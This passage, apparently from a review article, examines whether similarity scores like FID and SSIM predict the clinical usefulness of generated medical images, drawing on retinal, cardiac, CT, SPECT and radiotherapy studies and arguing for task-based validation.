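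The images came from ten StyleGAN3 snapshots saved during training and from a diffusion model run with seven different numbers of steps. The comparison of FID with F1 used Kendall's τ, which is the share of version pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Since a lower FID and a higher F1 are better, τ would be −1 for a perfect predictor.

For StyleGAN3, τ was +0.69, which means that in 38 of the 45 pairs, the snapshot with the worse FID trained the better classifiers. FID fell from 176 to 17 over the training run, so a developer who kept training until FID was lowest would probably have ended up with one of the least useful snapshots. The result was statistically significant, but all ten snapshots come from a single training run, and another run might behave differently.

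For the diffusion model, τ was −0.24, which is in the right direction but not significant. The result was similar in the second task, where the team generated cross-sections of the retina from outlines of its layers, trained segmentation networks on them and found a τ of −0.14 between FID and Dice. These two results are weaker evidence than the first. With seven versions, 18 of the 21 pairs must agree in direction for τ to be significant, so even a moderately useful FID would not have given a significant result. The segmentation data also had only 50 test images, far too few for a stable FID.

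Wu and colleagues calculated seven scores, including KID and a Fréchet distance with features from RETFound, a network trained on retinal images, but changing the score did not help. The seven mostly ranked the generators alike, so their rankings were wrong in similar ways, and the Fréchet distance with retinal features had a τ of +0.64 for StyleGAN3. The team does not claim to know why, but suggests that the versions with better scores may have produced less variety or too few difficult cases, or that some images did not match their labels.

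### A gain that peaks and then falls

Wallace, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric for Augmenting Small Dataset Retinal Image Segmentation*, examined how the gain from synthetic training images varies with FID. The task was to outline pockets of fluid in retinal cross-sections from people with diabetes. They trained several GANs on 650 scans to generate new scans with matching outlines, then added these to the original 650. Because a segmentation network's score depends partly on its random starting point, they trained at least 30 networks for every point on their graphs.

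Synthetic image sets with a high FID hardly improved the networks, no matter how many images the team added. Sets with a moderate FID helped at first, but the benefit shrank once the training set reached about 1,000 images. Sets with the lowest FIDs gave the largest and longest-lasting gains. So far, these results are good evidence that FID can indicate how useful synthetic images are for training.

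The team then fitted four curves to the gains: a flat line, a sloping line, one that rises ever faster as FID approaches zero, and a hump. The hump has the formula

gain in Dice = A × exp(−½ × ((ln FID − μ) / σ)²)

where A is the height of the peak, μ sets its position and σ its width. For synthetic images, the hump explained the results best at every amount of added data, by a factor of between about 5 and 72 over the next-best curve. When the team nearly doubled the training set, the best fit had A = 0.057, μ = 4.552 and σ = 0.467. The peak is at e^4.552, an FID of about 95. The same curve predicts a gain of 0.006 at an FID of 257 and 0.032 at an FID of 57.5, so the most realistic set would bring only a little over half of the possible benefit. The peaks for the other amounts were between 93 and 108.

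A hump is plausible because copies of training scans improve FID but give the network nothing new to learn from. Wallace and colleagues suspect that their GANs memorised some of the 650 scans as the FID improved. But they had few sets with low FIDs and warn that the fits are less reliable there, so the left side of the hump is the least certain part. An FID of 95 is not a target for other studies, since FIDs from different studies are not comparable. Even within this study, the same FID did not mean the same benefit, because real scans that the team had flipped or blurred followed a different curve from the GAN images.

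Both retinal studies suggest that the synthetic images with the lowest FID are not necessarily the best training data. High FIDs accompanied poor results in the fluid study but good results for StyleGAN3 in the glaucoma study. The difference in tasks may explain this, since crude images could still help a classifier learn to recognize glaucoma but mislead a network that has to learn exact edges. Neither study tested this explanation.

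### Ultrasound from inside the throat

*Transesophageal Echocardiography Generation using Anatomical Models* (Oladokun, Abdulkareem and colleagues, 2024) compared FID with human judgement as guides to how useful synthetic heart images are for training. In transesophageal ultrasound, a doctor passes a probe down the patient's throat. This gives clear pictures of the heart but is unpleasant, so scans are scarce. The team cut slices through the 99 heart models that Gilbert and colleagues had built from CT, then used two GANs, CycleGAN and the newer CUT, to turn the slices into ultrasound images with known outlines.

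CUT had a better (lower) FID than CycleGAN, 188 against 230, but people found its images easier to recognise as synthetic. In a quiz with 120 images, two cardiologists recognised 97 percent of CUT's images as synthetic and 60 percent of CycleGAN's, and six researchers did about as well as the cardiologists. The team then trained networks to outline the left ventricle, using different shares of their 155 real training images with and without 351 synthetic ones. The table shows Dice scores on real test images.

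| Share of real images used | None | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | – | 0.547 | 0.479 | 0.511 | 0.535 | 0.670 |
| With CUT images | 0.349 | 0.502 | 0.482 | 0.495 | 0.636 | 0.695 |
| With CycleGAN images | 0.209 | 0.442 | 0.504 | 0.537 | 0.618 | 0.729 |

The best network was trained on all the real images plus CycleGAN's, and Oladokun and colleagues conclude that human judgement predicted the benefit better than FID. The table supports this only weakly. CycleGAN's images gave better results in three columns and CUT's in the other three, including the one with no real images, where the difference was largest. The scores are also noisy, since doubling the real data from 20 to 40 percent without adding synthetic images lowered Dice by 0.068. With 27 test images and two generators, the experiment is too small to show much about whether human judgement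 or FID is the better guide. It does show that the choice of generator depends on the mixture of real and synthetic images, because CUT was better for replacing real images but CycleGAN added more to the full real set.

The synthetic images added information that the real annotated set did not contain. The generators learned from 1,959 real images without annotations, and the outlines came from the heart models, so the cardiologists had no extra work.

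### Blurry images that train well

*Efficient Semantic Diffusion Architectures for Model Training on Synthetic Echocardiograms* (Stojanovski, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) compares six diffusion models that turn outlines of the heart into ultrasound images. One is the team's earlier model from *Echo from noise*. Two of the new models save computing time by working on compressed images, which makes their output visibly blurry. If an image's usefulness for training depended on its realism, this blurring should make the images less useful.

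The team trained segmentation networks only on generated images and tested them on 50 real patients. Networks trained on images from the blurriest model had the highest Dice, although the differences among the better models were not significant. The blurriest model needed less than a hundredth of the earlier model's computing time. In a second task, distinguishing two standard views of the heart, programs trained on its images also did nearly as well as programs trained on real ones.

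The comparison is limited because the team judged realism by eye and did not calculate FID. All the generators also started from the same real patients' outlines, so their images had much the same anatomy and differed mostly in texture and sharpness. The experiment suggests that a network can learn where the ventricle's edge lies from blurry images, as long as the edge is in the right place. It gives no reason to expect images with incorrect anatomy to work well as training data.

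### Ejection fraction as the test

*EchoNet-Synthetic* (Reynaud, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether synthetic ultrasound films of the heart could replace real ones for training a program to estimate EF. One diffusion model generates a picture of a heart, a filter rejects pictures that are too similar to a training patient's, and a second model animates the rest with a requested EF. The team trained an EF program on the synthetic films and tested it on real ones.

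On real films of adults, the program trained on synthetic films misestimated ejection fraction by 4.55 percentage points on average, compared with 3.98 for an identical program trained on real films. When Reynaud and colleagues tested the first program on synthetic films, its error was only 1.67 points. Testing only on their own synthetic films would have made those films seem far better for training than real ones. The researchers attribute the gap to remaining differences between synthetic and real films. Real labels also include human measurement errors, which a program cannot learn to predict.

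A year later the group nearly closed the gap with real data. *EchoFlow* (Reynaud, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) replaced the diffusion models with flow matching and kept more detail in the compressed images. Programs trained only on the new synthetic films had an error of 4.05 points on the same adults. Training on the real films gave a published error of 4.05 and an error of 3.98 when the group repeated the experiment, so the difference between synthetic and real films was no larger than the difference between the two real-film results. On three other collections, two of them of children, the error was 0.10 to 0.16 points higher with synthetic films than with real ones.

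These results are well above the review's median for replacement, and they held up under a strict privacy filter that rejected about 36 percent of the generated adult hearts as too similar to a training patient's. Without the filter, the error was 4.10 points, so the results did not depend on the films that most closely resembled real patients.

The generator did not reliably produce the requested EF, so Reynaud and colleagues ran an existing EF program on every synthetic film and used its estimate as the label. That program presumably learned from real films. The new program therefore learned partly by imitating the older one, and its accuracy depends on both that program and the films. The experiment shows that the synthetic films and corrected labels together can replace the real collection, but not that a film requested with an EF of 35 percent has that EF.

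In this comparison, FID correctly predicted which generated films would be most useful for training. Three generators had FIDs of 24.0, 17.4 and 7.9 on the films of adults, and the programs trained on their output had errors of 6.02, 4.55 and 4.05 points, respectively. The Fréchet Video Distance ranked the generators in the same order. The improvement in FID was large, but three generators are few, and they were successive designs from one group that improved in many ways at once.

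Generated films can be useful for training even if many of them show the wrong function for the patient, provided that each heart matches its label. PhaseFlow3D's generated frames trained a segmentation network almost as well as real ones, even though the system got many patients' ejection fractions wrong.

### Chamber volumes on ordinary CT

Heart chambers stand out on a CT scan when the patient has been injected with a contrast agent, which makes the blood bright. Without it, blood and muscle look almost the same, and experts can hardly trace the chambers. But millions of people have non-contrast CT scans for other reasons, such as lung cancer screening, that also show the heart. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and challenges of heart chamber segmentation from non-contrast CT scans*, trained a GAN to make contrast scans look like non-contrast ones. They could then reuse the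 outlines a radiologist had drawn on 292 contrast scans to train a segmentation network on the converted images.

The team, which did not develop PhaseFlow3D, tested the network on real ordinary scans of 36 patients. Each patient also had a contrast scan, on which the radiologist's outlines gave the reference volumes. The team compared three ways of converting the training scans by measuring the average volume error for each of the four chambers.

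- Their own method had the best FID, 13.3. Its error averaged 14.7 percent over the four chambers.
- CycleGAN had an FID of 14.2 and an average error of 14.2 percent.
- The standard version of CUT had the worst FID, 16.2, and an average error of 20.7 percent.

FID identified the worst method but did not separate the other two. CycleGAN had the lowest SSIM between contrast scans and their converted versions, although its volumes were about as accurate as those of the best method. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that small differences in FID may not matter for segmentation.

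A change to the segmentation network mattered more than the choice of generator. When the team kept the same converted scans but added a penalty for the largest distance between the network's outline and the correct one, the error in left ventricular volume fell from 34.8 to 20.8 percent. The three generators differed by less than 6 percentage points in that error. On converted test scans, both versions of the network had a Dice score of 0.91 for the left ventricle, so a test on synthetic images would have missed nearly all of the improvement. Because the score also depends on the network, two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same generator if they trained different networks on its output.

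Even the improved error of about 21 percent is large for a ventricle. Some of it may come from the scans rather than the network. Each patient's two scans were up to several weeks apart and neither was synchronised with the heartbeat, so they may show the ventricle at different moments of the beat. The team calls the error for the right ventricle an overestimate in one place and an underestimate in another, so its direction is unclear. They ask for further validation before anyone uses the method in a clinic.

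### Scores designed to predict usefulness

If FID is an unreliable guide, researchers could build a score whose purpose is to predict training value. Gatoula, Dimas and Iakovidis (2025), in *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility*, propose one called IUS, for classification. It starts from a classifier that they train on real images of the relevant kind, such as photographs of skin lesions. The classifier splits each image into four simple features: the balance of green and red, the balance of blue and yellow, the pattern of light and dark, and the coarseness of the texture. A separate small network examines each feature and gives a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly it favours a diagnosis. The classifier adds these numbers, f₁ to f₄, to a constant b and converts the total to a probability:

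probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄))

The four numbers form a profile of the image. Gatoula and colleagues average the profiles of real images that the classifier did not train on, then score each synthetic image by how close its profile is to that average. Suppose the classifier diagnoses real images of a disease mostly by their red colour, with f₁ near 0.8 and the others near zero. A synthetic image that it diagnosed by texture instead would have a very different profile and a low score, even if the diagnosis was correct. Unlike FID, this method lets a researcher see which feature caused a low score and discard individual images.

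In tests on endoscopy, skin and retinal images, selecting the synthetic images with high scores improved classification by up to 54.6 percent in relative terms, though a typical gain will be smaller. Calculating the score requires a classifier already trained for the task on real images, so a laboratory with very few real images may not be able to calculate it well. The real images used for the average must also be of one kind. If half of them push a feature to +0.8 and half to −0.8, the average is zero, and a synthetic image with no clear diagnosis would match it best.

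Gatoula and colleagues report that the method also works on X-rays and ultrasound. Without colour, however, only two of the four features remain, and neither measures anatomy. For EF or chamber volumes, a score of this kind would need features that depend on where the chamber wall lies, so the chamber would have to be outlined first.

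## The argument for task-based validation and the objections to it

A score that predicts usefulness has to start from a particular use. Scanner designers faced this problem long before generative models existed, when they had to decide whether a sharper picture or a less noisy one was better. Harrison Barrett and Kyle Myers gave an influential answer in papers from the late 1980s onwards and in their textbook, *Foundations of Image Science*. Recent work still cites the textbook, including *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method* (2026).

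### Task, observer, population and figure of merit

In their approach, any judgment of image quality must specify four things. The task is what someone wants from the image, such as finding a scar or estimating EF. The observer is whoever or whatever does the task, which can be a radiologist, a measuring program or a mathematical stand-in for a person. The population is the range of patients the images come from. The figure of merit is the number that summarises how well the observer did, such as the share of scars found. *Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* describes this as the accepted framework for judging medical imaging systems.

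By this standard, the claim "the model produces high-quality heart MRI" is incomplete. A complete version would be "cardiologists who trace these films measure ejection fraction to within 5 percentage points in adults with heart failure." That could be true even if the same claim about children is false.

For detection tasks, the observer rates how strongly each image suggests disease. The detectability index, d′, is the difference between the average ratings for diseased and healthy patients, divided by the spread within each group. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a d′ of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76.

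*Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) explains that engineers often use mathematical observers because tests with human observers are slow and expensive. Some mathematical observers imitate people, while the ideal observer uses all the information in the image that is relevant to the task, so no person or program can do better.

### What processing cannot add

The ideal observer puts a limit on what a generated image can show. Let D be a patient's true condition, X the scan, and Y a new image that a program makes from X alone. The data-processing inequality then applies:

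I(D; Y) ≤ I(D; X)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No program can produce an image that contains more information about the patient than the scan did. Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) conclude from this, in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, that no processing can improve the ideal observer's performance.

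People are not ideal observers, so processing can still help them. A radiologist who misses a faint tumour in a grainy picture may notice it after software removes the grain, although the tumour was already in the data. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) proposes counting only the information that a given class of observers can use. This helps explain how a processed image can be more useful without containing new information.

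A generator such as PhaseFlow3D also draws on what it learned from other patients, but what it adds is still a guess about this patient. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff writing in their own names, states that AI "cannot add patient-specific information into an image".

Suppose two equally common kinds of patient have identical scans of the full heart, but one kind has an EF of 40 and the other 60. A generator given only that scan has no way to distinguish them. If it gives everyone the average, 50, it is wrong by 10 points every time. If it picks 40 or 60 at random, it is right half the time and wrong by 20 points otherwise, so its average error is also 10 points.

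The ranking of these two generators depends on the similarity score. The Fréchet distance between the real and generated EFs is 100 for the generator that averages and zero for the one that picks at random, but the mean squared error is 100 for the first and 200 for the second. Neither generator can determine the patient's own EF, which would take more input, such as a second frame.

### Four premises

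The argument for task-based validation runs as follows:

1. The clinical value of an image lies in the decisions and measurements that people draw from it.
2. A similarity score does not fix those decisions and measurements.
3. It does not predict them reliably either.
4. Researchers can check them directly.

If these premises are true, anyone who claims that generated images are fit for a clinical use should test them for that use. The argument depends most on the last two premises. A similarity score could be useful evidence even if it doesn't determine the clinical measurements, just as doctors take a patient's temperature because fever and infection often go together. And if nobody could check the measurements directly, an imperfect score might be the best evidence available.

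### One scan, many uses

Delfino and colleagues defend the premise that an image's value depends on the decisions made from it. They argue that doctors order a scan to answer a specific question about a specific patient. They distinguish three ways to judge an image: task-based tests, readers' overall ratings, and computed scores such as SSIM. Only a task-based test shows whether the image can answer the doctor's question. The premise also covers images that no doctor will read, if "decisions" includes those of a program trained on them.

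The harder objection is that people can use one image for many tasks. Konz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Perceptual Metrics for Medical Image Translation*, therefore warn that testing converted scans by segmentation alone may be "overly reductionist". They would prefer scores that don't depend on a task, but found none that worked consistently.

Four models made breast MRI from one manufacturer's scanner look like another's and turned MRI of the lower spine into CT. Networks trained on real scans of the target type then outlined the dense breast tissue or the bone in the converted images. The table compares these outlines with the correct ones.

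| | Breast: FID | Breast: Dice | Spine: FID | Spine: Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 144 | 0.651 | 323 | 0.007 |
| CycleGAN | 107 | 0.529 | 210 | 0.229 |
| MaskGAN | 118 | 0.277 | 248 | 0.158 |
| UNSB | 156 | 0.646 | 208 | 0.138 |
| SPADE | 119 | 0.707 | 251 | 0.942 |

FID was a poor guide to segmentation performance. CycleGAN and MaskGAN both improved FID on the breast scans but made the dense tissue harder to outline than it was without conversion. On the spine scans, SPADE had the worst FID of the four models but by far the best Dice score. The team notes that the datasets were small, which makes FID unreliable.

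But SPADE's high Dice score comes largely from its input. The other models convert the patient's scan, whereas SPADE receives only the outlines and generates a realistic image from them. The bones therefore appear where they were outlined, and a tumour that nobody outlined disappears. A team that relied on this test would pick the model that discards the most information about the patient.

So the objection is right about any single check, but it is a weak argument for similarity scores. A score that covered every use would have to track each of them, and FID did not track these two uses.

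Regulators face the same difficulty. Delfino and colleagues explain that many imaging devices enter the US market for very general purposes, based on laboratory tests and overall ratings of sample images. They consider it unfeasible to test such a device on every possible task, and warn users not to assume that it suits all of them.

### The same score, a different answer

One counterexample for each type of score is enough to show that similarity does not determine a clinical measurement. FID can be zero even when every patient has received someone else's scan. For scores that compare an image with the patient's own scan, a perfect result means the images are identical, so every measurement must agree, but measurements can still differ when the score is nearly perfect.

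Delfino and colleagues reconstructed a brain MRI scan with a simulated lesion from less data than a full scan collects, as hospitals do to save time. At four-fold acceleration, the lesion was visible in both the conventional and the neural network reconstructions. At eight-fold acceleration, it vanished from both. The conventional image was so poor that a radiologist would distrust it, but the network's image looked good enough to read. The network's image also had a lower pixel error than the conventional four-fold image, which still showed the lesion.

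They also describe a study of real patients by Jensen and colleagues, in which three readers looked for liver metastases on CT. With the standard dose and a conventional reconstruction method, the readers found 159 of 161. With a reduced dose and AI reconstruction, they found only 136 but rated the images slightly higher (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), so the ratings did not reveal the loss in detection. The dose and the reconstruction method changed together, so the study can't show which caused the loss.

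### Denoising heart perfusion scans

Experiments can show how often similarity scores mislead in practice. Yu and colleagues studied scans of the blood supply to the heart muscle. A doctor injects a radioactive tracer, which healthy muscle takes up from the blood, and a SPECT camera records the radiation. Muscle with a poor blood supply shows up as a dark patch, called a defect. A smaller dose of tracer exposes the patient to less radiation but gives a grainier picture, so researchers train networks to predict the normal-dose picture from the low-dose one.

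The team simulated the whole process, so they knew which patients had a defect. They created 4,800 virtual patients with varied bodies, hearts and tracer uptake, and gave half of them one of four defects that differed in size, darkness or position. They simulated scans at the normal dose and at 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of it. They trained a separate network for each of the 16 combinations of defect and low dose, using 200 pairs of images, and tested it on 400 other pairs.

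The similarity test compared the denoised images with the normal-dose ones by pixel error and SSIM. The detection test used a mathematical observer that earlier studies had found to match people's performance on such scans. The observer takes a small square of the image centred on where the defect would be, reduces it to five numbers that describe detail at different scales, and combines those into a single number.

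Denoising significantly improved pixel error and SSIM for every defect at every dose, but it did not significantly change the AUC in any of the 16 cases. In some example images, the network erased a real defect, and in others it added a false one to a healthy heart. Yu and colleagues write that denoising often made detection worse, which is a stronger claim than the AUC results support, although d′ did fall for all four defects.

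In their explanation, the network reduced the defect's contrast as well as the noise. Suppose the gap between diseased and healthy hearts is 10 units and the spread is also 10, so d′ is 1. If denoising halves the spread to 5 but shrinks the gap to 4, d′ falls to 0.8 and the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.71, even though the image looks much cleaner.

The training goal probably contributes to the lost contrast. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible answers, and one trained on absolute error learns to predict the median, as Boussot, Hémon and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision*. Suppose healthy muscle has a brightness of 100, a defect has a brightness of 50, and a grainy patch has a 30 percent chance of being a defect. The best prediction is 85 for squared error, which looks like a faint smudge, and 100 for absolute error,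 which looks like healthy muscle.

The study tested one common type of network on simulated patients, and the observer knew where to look. Yu and colleagues draw no conclusion about denoising in general, but suggest that a training goal that accounts for the task might work better. *A task-specific deep-learning-based denoising approach for myocardial perfusion SPECT* (2023) describes a denoiser designed for this task.

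### Synthetic CT and radiation dose

Radiotherapy provides a larger test, on real patients. In the SynthRAD competitions, teams train models to predict a CT scan from an MRI scan or from cone-beam CT, a lower-quality scan that the treatment machine takes to position the patient. The organisers then score the predictions on held-out patients for similarity to the real CT and for how closely the radiation dose calculated on the predicted CT matches the dose calculated on the real one.

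To test the dose, they plan a treatment on the real CT and calculate what the same beams would deliver according to the synthetic one. They then compare the two doses point by point, using

γ = √((distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 2%)²)

The γ of a point on the synthetic CT is the smallest value found by comparing its dose with points on the real CT's dose map, and the point passes if γ is no more than 1. If the best match is at the same place and the dose is 1.5 percent off, γ is 0.75 and the point passes. If the best match is 1 millimetre away and 1.8 percent off, γ is 1.03 and the point fails. The gamma pass rate is the share of points that pass.

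The 2023 competition used brain and pelvis images from 1,080 patients. Huijben, Terpstra and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Computed Tomography for Radiotherapy*, summarise the result as "no significant correlation" between similarity and dose accuracy. But they report average rank correlations of 0.40 for ordinary X-ray (photon) treatment and 0.47 for proton treatment. The similarity scores correlated with each other at 0.88 or more.

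Small differences in similarity sometimes accompanied large differences in dose. On brain MRI from three hospitals, the average SSIM was 0.857, 0.831 and 0.852, while the photon pass rates were 99.7, 92.0 and 99.9 percent. Huijben and colleagues propose that an acceptable method should have average pass rates above 99 percent for photons and 97.5 percent for protons. Only one team met both criteria on the MRI task, and it did not win.

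The 2025 competition used data from 2,362 patients at five European hospitals and covered the head and neck, chest and abdomen. In *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy*, Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues (2026) report that brightness error was more strongly correlated with photon pass rate for CT predicted from cone-beam scans (absolute rank correlation 0.81) than for CT predicted from MRI (0.50). They conclude that image quality alone is not a sufficient surrogate for dose accuracy.

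Those correlations treat each patient's image from each team as one data point. Similarity scores look much better in the published team averages. Ranking the 12 MRI teams by average brightness error gives nearly the same order as ranking them by photon pass rate (correlation 0.92) or proton pass rate (0.99). For the 13 cone-beam teams, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.99. Brightness error would therefore have been a good basis for choosing among these methods.

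The premise that similarity scores don't predict clinical results is therefore too broad. In this competition, brightness error ranked methods well but was much less effective at finding the patients whose dose was wrong. An error in the path of a beam changes the dose, but an equal error elsewhere may not.

A good rank also doesn't mean that a method is good enough. The top six MRI teams had photon pass rates of 98.1 to 98.9 percent but proton pass rates of only 79.2 to 84.6 percent. Protons stop at a depth that depends on the tissue they pass through, so small errors in density matter more. The same synthetic CTs, with the same similarity scores, were much closer to acceptable for photon treatment than for proton treatment. Rogowski and colleagues caution that the way they planned the proton treatments may have lowered the proton pass rates.

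Similarity scores could be misleading at the bottom of the table. As a baseline, the organisers filled the outline of each patient's body with water. The lowest-ranked MRI team had a lower brightness error than this baseline (146 units against 309) but also a lower proton pass rate (55 percent against 60).

Another dose measure compares how much radiation the tumour and nearby organs receive. Across individual images, it had almost no correlation with any other measure, including the other dose measures. Rogowski and colleagues take this as a sign that it captures something the others miss. That may be so, but for photons, ranking the MRI teams by their average on this measure gives almost the same order as ranking them by brightness error (correlation 0.94), so much of the disagreement between the measures may be variation from patient to patient.

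### When the reference scan is out of line

The real CT and the MRI in such a test come from different sessions, and the patient's organs have moved in between. The organisers therefore warp the real CT to line it up with the MRI, a step called registration. Boussot and colleagues, who competed in SynthRAD, trained one set of networks on scans aligned by the organisers' method and another on scans aligned by a different method. They then scored both sets against references aligned by each method.

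On the MRI task, the networks trained with the organisers' alignment had a lower error than the other networks when the reference used that alignment (67.0 against 72.5). When the reference used the other alignment, the other networks had the lower error (63.6 against 68.3). The patients and networks were the same in both comparisons, so the ranking depended on which alignment the reference used.

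The team compared the networks on 24 patients whose alignment experts had refined by hand. Networks trained with the alternative alignment scored 88.5, against 97.4 for those trained with the organisers' alignment (lower is better). They also did better on cone-beam scans simulated from the CT itself, which need no alignment. In one example, a network trained with the organisers' alignment put the diaphragm and the edge of the heart in different places from where the MRI showed them.

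This problem affects dose as well as similarity, because SynthRAD calculated the reference dose on the same deformed CT. Task-based checks therefore also depend on an accurate reference. Chamber volumes are less affected by this error, because a heart that sits a few millimetres to one side still has the same volumes.

### What direct checks cost

Konz, Chen and colleagues also object that a segmentation test needs expert outlines, both to train the network and to evaluate it. The SynthRAD organisers showed that researchers can automate much of the work, scoring 25 entries on 11 measures, including photon and proton dose. But they relied on a planning system and an organ-outlining program that others had already built, and a team working on a rare disease may have neither.

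Validation needs far fewer labels than training. In the earlier example, where the generator's EF differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, 100 patients would be enough to estimate each limit of agreement to within about 2 points, which is adequate for many purposes. Cardiologists would have to trace the heart at two moments of the beat in each of 100 generated films, and tracings of the real scans may already exist from the patients' care.

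*CT metal artifact reduction algorithms* favours mathematical observers over human readers because they are cheaper, easier to standardise and more reproducible. *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography* describes them as typical of early-stage studies on virtual patients. Yu and colleagues see such studies as a way to identify promising methods before testing them on people. However, an observer that matches human readers on one task may not match them on another, and virtual patients may lack features of real ones.

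Developers can therefore check generated images directly for a stated use, though not for every use. A developer who can check only ejection fraction can still make an honest claim about it.

### Training for the check

Boussot and colleagues raise the concern, associated with the economist Charles Goodhart, that an indicator can become unreliable once people optimise for it. This may have happened in SynthRAD 2025, where the organisers used the program TotalSegmentator to outline organs on the real and synthetic scans, then compared the outlines. At least three of the top five MRI teams had trained their models with features from that program or from a network taught with its outlines. Their Dice scores may be high partly because their images suit TotalSegmentator rather than because the anatomy is accurate.

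Dose provides an independent check because none of these teams listed a dose penalty in its training. All three were also in the top five for both photon and proton pass rates, so their advantage was probably real. Without such a check, a low error on a clinical measurement can be seriously misleading. The PhaseFlow version with the lowest EF error, for example, produced visually unusable images.

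To keep training and testing separate, Boussot and colleagues trained a network with features from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, and tested it with TotalSegmentator. The Dice score on the MRI task rose from 0.711 to 0.738.

This objection also applies to similarity scores, because developers can train for FID too. But if a model trained for EF gives the right EF for new patients, and cardiologists who had no part in the training confirm it, doctors have the number they wanted, whereas a model trained to a low FID gives them nothing they can act on.

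Measurements miss some problems, such as copied scans, which can be found only by comparing the generated images with the training images. A team can find missing kinds of case more easily by comparing the spread of chamber sizes, as with the right ventricles that Özdemir and Eroğul measured.

### What similarity scores are good for

The best argument for similarity scores is that they are practical. Developers can calculate FID throughout training because it requires no expert, no outlines and no decision about what the images are for. Scores that compare pairs of images require a reference scan but no labels.

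Similarity scores can also detect smaller differences between models. In SynthRAD 2025, brightness error, PSNR and SSIM differed significantly between most pairs of MRI teams, while the dose measures did so for fewer pairs. This sensitivity is useful for tuning, when a developer wants to know quickly whether a change helped, but less useful for deciding whether the change matters to a patient. The brightness error of the top six MRI teams ranged from 64.8 to 83.3 units, while their photon pass rates differed by less than one percentage point.

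Similarity scores are good at exposing gross failures. In the 2023 competition, two teams did far worse in the final test than in earlier rounds because of programming errors or misread details of the data. After both submitted corrected versions, one rose from ninth place to second in the ranking based only on similarity scores. These scores also cover the whole image, so they can reflect a fault that nobody thought to measure, such as a missing rib in a heart scan checked only for EF.

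Delfino and colleagues would like to see validated scores that could stand in for task-based tests. Finding such a score requires running the task-based test at least once. Konz, Chen and colleagues found that SWD, which compares patterns of pixels without a trained network, tracked segmentation fairly well when the models converted breast MRI between scanners, but failed to do so when they converted spine MRI to CT. They needed segmentation outlines to discover this. Once a team has established that a score tracks the task, the score can reasonably guide small changes to the same model, as FID did among the versions of PhaseFlow3D that kept the motion decoder. The task-based test should be repeated for a new type of model or a new group of patients.

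## Choosing the checks for a stated use

The right direct check depends on what the images are for. For each of five common uses, the table lists the check that determines whether the images are fit, supporting evidence that isn't sufficient alone, and what, if anything, a similarity score can add.

| Use | Decisive check | Supporting evidence | What a similarity score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in for a patient's scan | Agreement with the same patient's real scan on the measurement or diagnosis, within margins fixed beforehand | Doctors' comments on faults nobody measured; a count of patients who cross a treatment cut-off | Exposes broken images; guides small changes to one model |
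| Training data | A program trained with the images does better, or no worse, on real scans from other hospitals | Comparison with ordinary augmentation; spread of anatomy | Weeds out the worst generators before anyone trains a program |
| Simulated trials | The simulated trial reaches the same conclusion as a real one | Spread of anatomy and disease among the virtual patients | Shows whether texture and noise resemble a real scanner's |
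| Sharing data without identifying patients | A search for copies of training scans, and an attempt to identify people | The training-data check, to show the set is worth sharing | Nothing on privacy, since copying improves the score |
| Teaching | Specialists confirm that each image shows the intended disease in correct anatomy | A real-or-generated test | Very little |

The training check is well known, but many papers omit it or run it without external data. Of the 160 studies that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed, 101 reported an automated image quality score and 50 included human readers. They call for rigorous external validation before anyone uses generated images in clinical software.

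A simulated trial needs a real one for comparison. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018) describes how the VICTRE team generated 2,986 virtual patients with the breast sizes and densities of a screening population, designed the simulation to replicate a trial with real patients and radiologists, and compared the results. A simulated trial can rank two machines correctly even if its virtual patients look slightly wrong, so whether it reaches the same conclusion as the real trial matters more than how realistic the patients look. But agreement on one pair of machines is weaker evidence about a third that works differently.

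For data sharing, *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence* gives the usual argument for privacy, which is that generated patients reproduce the statistics of a group and so "can hardly be traced back" to the originals. That holds only if the generator hasn't memorised anyone, and spot checks are too weak to show this. If a researcher inspects 300 random images from a set of 10,000 and finds no copies, as many as 100 images (1 percent) could still be copies. A program should therefore compare every generated image with every training scan.

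Teaching images are the easiest to check, because a specialist can look at each one before a student does. The choice of specialist matters. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a news release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of X-rays made by GPT-4o. Years of experience did not predict how well radiologists spotted the generated images, but specialists in bones and joints did significantly better than other radiologists.

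### A plan for predicted end-systolic scans

Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts the end-systolic MRI slices of a left ventricle from the real end-diastolic ones, for adults whose movement during the scan spoiled the end-systolic images. The hospital wants the ejection fraction (EF), so that is the quantity to test. The end-diastolic volume comes from the real scan, so all the error in the EF comes from the predicted end-systolic volume. If the ventricle holds 150 millilitres at end-diastole, each 1.5 millilitres of error in the predicted volume changes the EF by one percentage point.

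The team needs one margin for the average error and another for individual patients, and should write both down before it sees any results. Reader variability gives a starting point. The clinicians in Davies and colleagues' rescan study had a minimal detectable change of 8.7 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 8.7 / 2.77, or 3.1 points, for one measurement. A 3-point margin for the average error is therefore about the same size as the standard error of one clinician's measurement.

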